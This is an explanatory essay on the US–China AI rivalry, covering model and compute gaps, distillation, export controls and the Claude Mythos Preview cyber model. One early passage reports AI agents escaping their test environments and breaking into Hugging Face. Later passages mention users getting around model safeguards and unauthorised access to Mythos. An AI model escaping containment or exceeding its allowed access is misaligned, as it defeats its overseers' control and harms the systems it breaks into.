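# Does Leading in AI Bring Political Advantage, and What Would It Cost to Slow Down for Safety?

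## What does it mean to lead in AI, and how far ahead is the United States?

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence, and both governments treat AI as a source of national power. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reports that American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. This rivalry has given rise to an argument against slowing down for safety. It holds that the country leading in AI gains power over its rivals, so slowing down would give up both the lead and that power, however good the reasons.

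Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, defends the first step in detail. Anthropic expects AI to become capable enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. The second step is hard to reconcile with later calls to slow down. By October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and so had Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, as Parrack recounts in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Wanting both a lead and a slower pace makes little sense unless slowing does less harm than the argument supposes, or the alternative is worse.

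A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by running a program that processes vast amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, which makes their models "open-weight", while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private and sell access to the models. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning specialised chips and the computing work they do.

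Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Current methods achieve this imperfectly. Parrack notes that in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Loss of control would be a far worse and more lasting failure, in which people could no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Those who want a slower pace fear that this loop would move too fast for people to keep control of the models it produces.

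### Four kinds of political advantage

Political advantage means a greater ability to get one's way with other states, or with one's own government and public. A lead in AI might provide it in several ways, and not all of them require the same kind of lead.

Military coercion means using force or the threat of it to make another state give way. Anthropic gives the example of cyber attacks. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure. The most extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

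In diplomatic bargaining, the leader merely gets better terms or gets the other side to negotiate at all. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The Cipher Brief quotes him as saying that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are in the lead". This is one official's explanation, and his government has good reason to credit its own strength.

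Setting rules and standards is the advantage Anthropic stresses most. It expects the political systems in which the most advanced AI is created to shape the norms for everyone. But its pessimistic scenario for 2028 shows another route to the same influence. Chinese firms supply poorer countries with many cheap data centres running second-tier models, and Beijing gains sway over those markets without ever having the best model.

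AI could also bring political influence at home. Authoritarian rule has always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, as Anthropic points out, and capable AI could remove that dependence. Companies and political movements may turn a strong position in AI into influence over their own government. Neither effect requires a lead over a foreign rival.

The gap between the United States and China looks quite different depending on whether you compare the quality of their best models, the amount of compute they have, or how widely people use their AI. People who talk about "the AI race" tend to treat these three measures as one.

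### The lead in model quality

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that China would probably match American models within that year, but by this measure it did not.

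The most careful estimates for 2026 come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and it performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

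To measure the gap in months, CAISI first tests models on tasks in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. It then applies item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model that scores 400 points higher on the resulting scale has ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI can then look back for the date when an American model matched a given model's score.

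Other measurements seem to contradict this. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and described the gap as "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state, reports both that last figure and Stanford's in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), but both originate outside China.

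The gap then apparently widened sharply. According to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, on 8 December 2026. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the difference had been four points.

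Most of the contradiction comes from differences in how hard the tests are. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which on its own would suggest a tie. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. When a test is easy for all the models, their scores will be close even if their abilities are not. Questions from public tests can also end up in training data. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI used problems the model could not have seen and found it well below the older Opus 4.6.

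Artificial Analysis changed its test in this direction during 2026. Private questions now carry 60% of the weight and complex multi-step tasks 55%, so the gap grew from four points to 18 partly because the test got harder. But Huxiu attributes the last part of that growth, from 12 points to 18, to a burst of American releases. The best American score rose seven points in a little over a month, while the best Chinese score rose one.

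The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, since it looks small just after a strong Chinese release and large just after an American one. When the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported alarm in Washington that the American lead was vanishing. The model ranked third in the world that month, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Yet a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), placed it significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by October the best open-weight model was about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models had been six or seven months earlier.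 In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index, five points above the previous record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That same month Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lag at up to nine months.

A reasonable estimate of the US lead over China at the end of 2026 is roughly six to nine months, though it could be off in either direction. Companies in both countries hold models back from the public, and Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have little view of the unreleased Chinese ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose report appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), prefers a range of three to 12 months. The range is wide, but it probably reflects how much anyone knows.

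### The lead in compute

The American lead is much larger in compute, and estimates of it vary mainly with what people count. Parrack, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Anthropic cites a study that puts the ratio at 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its restrictions on Chinese access. Two counts by Epoch AI are based on more visible evidence. *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to work out where chips have ended up, and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses company accounts and analysts' estimates to work out who owns them.

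| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% of world total | about 10%, including Chinese-made chips | about 7 to 1 |
| Who owned it at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, April 2026) | over 70%, counting five companies only | just over 5% | about 14 to 1 |
| National AI compute (Parrack, October 2026) | – | – | about 9 to 1 |
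| National access if controls tighten (study cited by Anthropic, May 2026) | – | – | about 11 to 1 |

The ownership count overstates the gap because it leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (a chip that first shipped in 2022 and is now the usual unit for comparing compute) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all Chinese compute. As a rough correction, adding the smuggled chips multiplies Chinese holdings by about one and a half and lowers the ratio from 14 to 1 to a little over 9 to 1, close to Parrack's figure. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the agreement may be luck.

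National totals also don't measure what any one laboratory has to work with. Parrack compares a leading American developer with a Chinese counterpart and finds a ratio of only about 3.5 to 1.

China's own chip production is unlikely to narrow the US lead in computing power soon. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is similar. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, with each Nvidia chip nearly seven times as powerful by its specifications. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is just under 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's error range. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028.

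These percentages compare one company's yearly output with another's. They don't measure the two countries' stocks of compute, since China also has Nvidia chips, bought or smuggled, and the United States has many chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. They do indicate how the two stocks are changing relative to each other. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months. Most of the world's compute is therefore recent, and a country that can't make or buy the newest chips quickly falls behind.

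### The lead in adoption

The United States is weakest on adoption, which is also where the data are worst. The Cipher Brief reports that the Stanford AI Index ranks it 24th in the world for domestic adoption, at 28%, well behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%. So having the best models doesn't lead a population to use them. These figures aren't direct evidence about China, where the government has made spreading AI through industry and the state a priority under a programme called AI+.

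One measure of use abroad comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. It publishes how many tokens (fragments of text) each model handles. According to China Daily, the most-used model over the 30 days to 7 October 2026 was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with about 85 trillion tokens. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion, followed by a model from the Chinese internet company Tencent, and the phone maker Xiaomi had two in the top ten. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees this variety as China's real strength, because the United States has three leaders while China has a changing group of dozens of developers good enough to affect what everyone else can charge.

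OpenRouter's customers are not a representative sample, however. They are developers who shop around, often on price, and the count leaves out large companies that contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. Tokens also measure the volume of use, not its value. By revenue, the United States leads instead. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Downloads are an even looser measure, since a downloaded model may never be used. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI found in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since that January.

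Chinese models have spread largely because they were cheap and came with permissive licences. The Center for a New American Security found them selling on OpenRouter for as little as one-seventeenth the price of comparable American models. That price advantage may be disappearing. In the December figures from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. A model with a low price per token can still cost more per task if it needs many more tokens to finish the job. Open weights still matter to users who want to run a model on their own machines without depending on a foreign supplier, which a closed American model doesn't allow even at a lower price.

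### How a lead leaks

A lead of seven or nine months is worth less if the follower can close it by copying. Four ways of doing this matter most, two involving models and two involving chips.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. A company opens accounts with an American developer (thousands of fraudulent ones, according to Anthropic), asks the developer's model large numbers of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. This gives it near-frontier ability for a fraction of the cost, without access to the original model's weights, though the training still takes a fair amount of compute. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation as a "back door" on which the country's AI companies depend, and a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, who called it a shortcut.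 Anthropic is a target of distillation and competes with the companies it accuses. There is good evidence that distillation happens, but none that shows how many months of the gap it has closed.

Stealing a model's weights would be more drastic, because the thief would have the model at full strength and need only the chips to run it. Parrack thinks frontier developers are not on course to secure themselves against a determined state, and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take much of it overnight through stolen weights, copied research secrets or distillation.

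Some chips are smuggled into China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Trade statistics suggest that some goods pass through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI infers from the gap that about $3 billion in chips was smuggled, although customs data can differ for other reasons.

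The remaining route is legal, because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. A Chinese company may therefore rent time on advanced American chips in a data centre outside China. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. How much compute China obtains this way is unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud companies face no cap on what one customer may rent and don't publish the figures. Every ratio in the table above therefore understates China's position by an unknown amount.

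### What export controls do

The United States tries to protect its lead mainly through export controls, which restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* stresses that restricting chips is a means of limiting China's progress in advanced AI.

The controls on machinery may matter more in the long run than the controls on chips. Without advanced lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon, China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, can't go much beyond its present technology before the end of the decade. Nvidia's supplier, TSMC in Taiwan, fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC. Huawei's tightest constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. In 2025 Huawei relied largely on parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, many of them stockpiled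 or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects those stocks to run out this year. Smuggling more memory wouldn't let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. Even if it obtained ten times the entire Chinese supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output, because by then its weak processors would limit it.

Washington can also choose to undo much of this. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The US government has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. No chips had arrived when The Cipher Brief reported on this after the May summit, because Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic chips.

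The controls do not cover rented compute or distillation. Two bills before Congress address parts of the problem. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write congressional review of advanced chip sales into law, and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a legal framework against distillation. Anthropic wants the US government to close the gaps in access to chips and models together, and believes this could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

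Whether tighter controls would widen the American lead depends on why the United States is only some months ahead despite having about nine times the compute. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers keep up by using American chips and copying American models, so stopping both would let the gap grow. Another explanation is that scarcity has made Chinese developers efficient. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese firms as taking a leaner path than American ones, and if that is what keeps them close, tighter controls would widen the lead less than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic replies that discovering efficient methods takes experiments, which need compute, so the side with more chips should eventually become more efficient too. The gap widened in late 2026 as Chinese developers faced chip shortages and a crackdown on distillation, which fits Anthropic's explanation. But American developers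 were also releasing models unusually quickly, and a few months of scores can't show how much each factor contributed.

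## How could a lead in AI become power over other states?

Protecting a lead in AI with export controls is worthwhile only if the lead brings power. The argument that it does depends on all three of these premises: AI can produce capabilities that change the balance of power, the leading country gets those capabilities first and can use them before its rivals catch up, and the resulting gains last even if a rival builds the same models a year later. A country could have the world's best models for years and gain little politically if they were only slightly better than its rivals' models at the same tasks.

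### Decisive and ordinary advantage

People who make this argument disagree about how much power is at stake. The largest claim is that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defined as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". That threshold depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that a technology good enough to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now. Several countries can already threaten nuclear destruction, but none of them rules the world. Domination may be much harder than threatening destruction because the dominant power may also have to be safe from any retaliation.

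An ordinary advantage, however large, leaves other states able to refuse the leading state's demands. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz imagines a United States that could defeat China and its partners in a war, but only with sizable losses. It might also have a much stronger bargaining position and still have to compromise. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but Mateusz counts all three wars as failures, even though it toppled the government in Iraq.

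Advocates of racing rarely use Bostrom's term. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has written of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's, which seems hasty, because a country can have robust military superiority over another and still be unable to dictate its trade policy, let alone its form of government. So evidence that AI strengthens the leading country's armed forces doesn't by itself show that the country could dominate other states.

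### What AI could give the leader

Cyber operations are the mechanism with the most evidence. To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. A model that does both quickly could help a state spy on a rival's government, steal its research or prepare to shut down its power grid. It could also find flaws in the state's own software for engineers to fix. This could give the leader an advantage in both attack and defense for as long as the rival has no similar model.

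Faster weapons research would take longer to matter but could change more. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, with the technology for detecting submarines. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes this field advance ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century of progress, producing sensors that planners now expect around 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond the level now forecast for the end of that submarine's service life.

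Submarines matter because an enemy who can't find them can't destroy them, and so has to expect nuclear retaliation for any attack. This example involves American submarines, so it describes what the United States would have to fear if a rival led in AI.

The tenfold figure is an assumption. It matches the ambition of Microsoft's chief executive, whom Pruet and colleagues quote as wanting to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also describe how new materials could lead to better sensors for detecting submarines. A submarine's metal hull disturbs the magnetic field around it, and superconductors are exceptionally sensitive to such disturbances. If AI helped researchers discover materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, navies could use superconducting sensors in the field more easily and spread them over large areas. When the paper appeared in February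 2026, nobody had confirmed such a discovery. Even with the right material, someone would have to manufacture the sensors and lay them across an ocean, and faster science would not speed up that work tenfold.

AI might also uncover secrets without anyone stealing them. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered it and kept it secret for years, but researchers outside the agency found it independently. A sufficiently capable model could rediscover guarded weapons physics or algorithms in the same way, inside a data centre where rivals could not observe the work.

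A decisive advantage over China would probably depend on finding its hidden nuclear forces. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, doubts that AI could make a nuclear-armed state safe to attack. A disarming strike has to destroy almost every weapon at once, which requires an enormous number of things to go right the first time, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent.

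The defender can respond in many ways, and Fearon argues that it doesn't need equally good AI to do so. It can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, set up decoys, or make choices by coin flip so that no model can predict them. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance. A state that can still destroy some of its enemy's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the enemy's drones are, and it can resist coercion over its most vital interests.

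This is a strong argument against decisive advantage but a much weaker one against ordinary advantage. Nuclear weapons offer little protection in a dispute over export markets or a hacked ministry, because a threat to destroy cities is hard to believe in such cases. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, argues that leaders act on what they think a rival's AI can do. A government might give way to a capability that doesn't exist, or try to sabotage it.

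Economic growth could add to a country's power even without new weapons. Pruet and colleagues argue that long-run shifts in economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. They cite a model by Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years. That result assumes training artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) takes only 2,500 times as much computing as training the largest models so far. A country that had such growth a few years before its rivals could pay for a larger military and offer other countries more in return for support.

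But the model covers the whole world and doesn't show how much of the growth the leader would keep. If running AI at scale takes a lot of compute, countries with many chips will benefit most. Pruet and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether a nation with ten times an adversary's compute could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. The United States has roughly ten times China's compute today.

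AI exports could give the leader influence over countries that are not its rivals. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that gets ahead in AI and shares the benefits with countries that support its strategy. A government that runs its tax office and hospitals on American models has a reason to accept American terms, because replacing the models would be expensive and Washington might cut off its access to them.

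### How a lead of months could grow

The present lead of six to nine months leaves little time to do any of this. The argument that it might be enough relies on recursive self-improvement.

Suppose a rival country is seven months behind when the leader's models become good enough to make AI research run five times faster. In the seven months the rival needs to reach the same point, the leader makes 35 months of progress, measured at the old rate. Then the rival speeds up too, and both advance at the same pace. The rival is still seven months behind on the calendar, but its models now trail by what used to be almost three years of progress. If the rival never managed to speed up, the gap would reach 55 months of progress at the old rate one year after the leader's speedup began.

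Anthropic expects AI self-improvement to magnify the American advantage in chips as well. As models do more of the research, extra compute should produce better algorithms faster, and the lead should become durable.

The argument fails most directly if the rival can copy the leader's models. If it can steal or distil each new model within two months, a fivefold pace puts the leader only ten months of progress ahead. A stolen research model would also speed up the rival's own work. The gap also closes if progress hits a limit, because once the leader stops improving, a rival seven months behind catches up in seven months. Faster research also does little to shorten the time it takes to build a factory or test a missile. If a new weapon takes five years to field, the other side has much of that time to find out about it and prepare.

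The value of 35 months of progress also depends on whether AI abilities improve gradually or in abrupt jumps, a distinction Pruet and colleagues draw. If improvement is gradual, the follower always has something slightly worse than the leader's and can live with waiting, whereas if it is abrupt, being first past a threshold may matter a great deal.

Pruet and colleagues give an example of a threshold from military planning. Some moves, such as reorganising an army's supply lines, can look attractive at first and turn out badly only several steps later. If one side's models reliably look ahead eight steps and the other's only six, the first side can set traps at the seventh step that the other can't see. The same two-step lead would be worth much less if both sides could already see past the trap. Pruet and colleagues also observe that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and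 writing together, so the developer who passes one important threshold first may well pass many first.

### From a temporary lead to lasting gains

Even a large lead brings no lasting advantage unless the leader uses it before it ends. Mateusz complains that advocates of racing mostly don't say what to do after "get there first", and treats Amodei as a partial exception. In Amodei's plan, a coalition isolates its adversaries until they are better off giving up the competition in return for a share of the benefits. The plan works only if the adversaries can't catch up in the meantime.

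The alternative would be force, which Mateusz doubts the United States would use. It did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s, when it was well ahead of the Soviet Union, or on Pyongyang in the early 2000s, although in both cases a rival was about to acquire or expand a dangerous capability. This is decent evidence that the United States would not launch a surprise attack on China. It is weaker evidence about how the United States would bargain, because it used its strength in negotiations throughout that period.

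Lasting gains seem most likely where the stakes are lower. A country that has built its public services around one supplier's models may keep using them long after a competitor has caught up, and stolen secrets can't be taken back. These gains fall far short of world domination, but they could outlast the lead that made them possible.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic describes how it expects a lead in AI to turn into power, dividing the competition into four fronts. Intelligence means having the most capable models, and Anthropic considers it the most important front. Domestic adoption means using AI well in a country's own economy and government. Global distribution means supplying the AI that the rest of the world runs on. Resilience means staying politically stable while AI changes the economy. Anthropic expects an ongoing contest, with no finish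 line after which one side has won.

In its favourable scenario, Washington has tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, and China doesn't match that year's new models until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. American defenders have used AI to close many of the security holes Chinese hackers used to enter their networks, and the overall advantage deters aggression. More countries want to join the leading coalition, which strengthens it and gives Washington more leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance.

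In the unfavourable scenario, the US government leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028. Beijing adopts them in its economy and armed forces faster than its rivals do, and Chinese military hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Cheap Chinese data centres spread abroad. Anthropic concludes that democracies would then have no security advantage over China in AI, although they developed the technology first.

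The United States still has the best models in that second scenario. So by Anthropic's own account, a lead of one to two years would help security a great deal, but a lead of a few months would add almost nothing if the rival adopts AI faster. The current lead is between the two.

Anthropic also claims that when a model gets better at military tasks such as autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms of drones, the government that controls it can field the improvement in "weeks, not years". Its evidence is that the Chinese armed forces already buy DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and assist cyber attacks. These purchases show interest in the technology, but not how quickly armed forces can field improvements. The claim is plausible for hacking, where the whole product is software, but much less plausible for anything that requires new equipment or training,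 because armed forces usually absorb new technology slowly.

Anthropic would profit from nearly everything it recommends. Tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, a crackdown on distillation would protect its product, and government promotion of American AI abroad would bring it customers. That is a reason to look at what its scenarios leave out, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong. Anthropic always pairs good policy with a large lead and bad policy with near-parity. It describes no future in which Washington tightens every control and China keeps up anyway, or one in which the United States gets its two-year lead and Beijing refuses to be swayed by it.

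### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

Anthropic's main evidence that AI had entered a new period was its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model is also the best available test of the wider argument, because for a while one American company had a strategically important capability that China lacked.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, explaining that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and Anthropic announced about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

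According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026), the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, also had access to Mythos. But the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year and labelled it a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Although the leading company was American, not every part of the American state could use its model as it liked.

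Tests confirmed that Mythos Preview's cyber capability was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed this attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten, though no one was defending either network.

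#### What defenders gained

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous model.

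Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model found 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were genuine and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Over those six weeks, the lead in AI helped uncover flaws much faster than they were fixed. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the projects' maintainers, 75 had been patched. The number was bound to be low so early, since the usual disclosure period is 90 days, but some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

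Many of the benefits also went to everyone. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, and would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. Once the developers fixed it, Chinese users could install the fix too. A government that leads in AI and wants to use such a flaw against a rival has to leave it unfixed, which leaves its own citizens exposed if the software is widely shared.

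#### How long the exclusivity lasted

Claude Mythos's lead in cyber attack ability over other US models lasted only weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a similar level, and AISI dates both models' jumps in ability to April. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

China took longer. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was still well behind the newest models. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It trailed both at developing exploits. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had built Fable 5 to block much cyber work,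 so the comparison with it may overstate GLM-5.3's relative ability.

A closer match came in December. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports on AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Kimi completed the attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. Ten attempts each are too few to make that difference meaningful, but the two models clearly performed at a similar level. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks.

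China therefore needed about eight months from the announcement of Mythos Preview to have an openly available model that matched its successor. This is close to the four to seven months that AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found for earlier models. By then, two newer OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 had managed to do. The United States had lost its exclusive hold on one capability but gained exclusive hold of another. This fits Anthropic's picture of an ongoing contest better than it fits a race with a single finish line.

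#### Whether it brought political gains

Mythos Preview got Beijing's attention. One Chinese analyst, quoted by Anthropic, wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, summarising a Bloomberg report, says that Chinese officials saw such models as potential weapons and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes.

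After the May summit, Bessent credited the American lead for the planned protocol on non-state actors. The protocol is the best candidate for a political gain from Mythos, but the gain is modest. Beijing has its own reasons to keep hacking tools away from criminals and terrorists, so it may have wanted the protocol anyway. There is no clear public example of China giving up something it valued because of Mythos. Intelligence gains are harder to rule out, since the National Security Agency would not announce what it found.

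The most visible use of the lead affected America's friends. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department placed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls covering every foreign person and every location abroad. Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had got into Mythos. Amazon and other companies had also warned that users could get around the models' safeguards.

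Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated at having to depend on decisions in Washington. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that it kept the power to withdraw access.

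Washington had shown that it could take the best models away from allied governments and companies overnight. That is a form of power, but there is little sign that Washington got anything in exchange, and using it gave the allies a reason to look for alternatives. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, drawing the lesson that "it is never a good idea to have one option". The European Union had launched a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier that month, so the cut-off did not cause it. But the cut-off was an example of the American "kill switch" that some Europeans had long feared, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

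## Why might the best models fail to bring political advantage?

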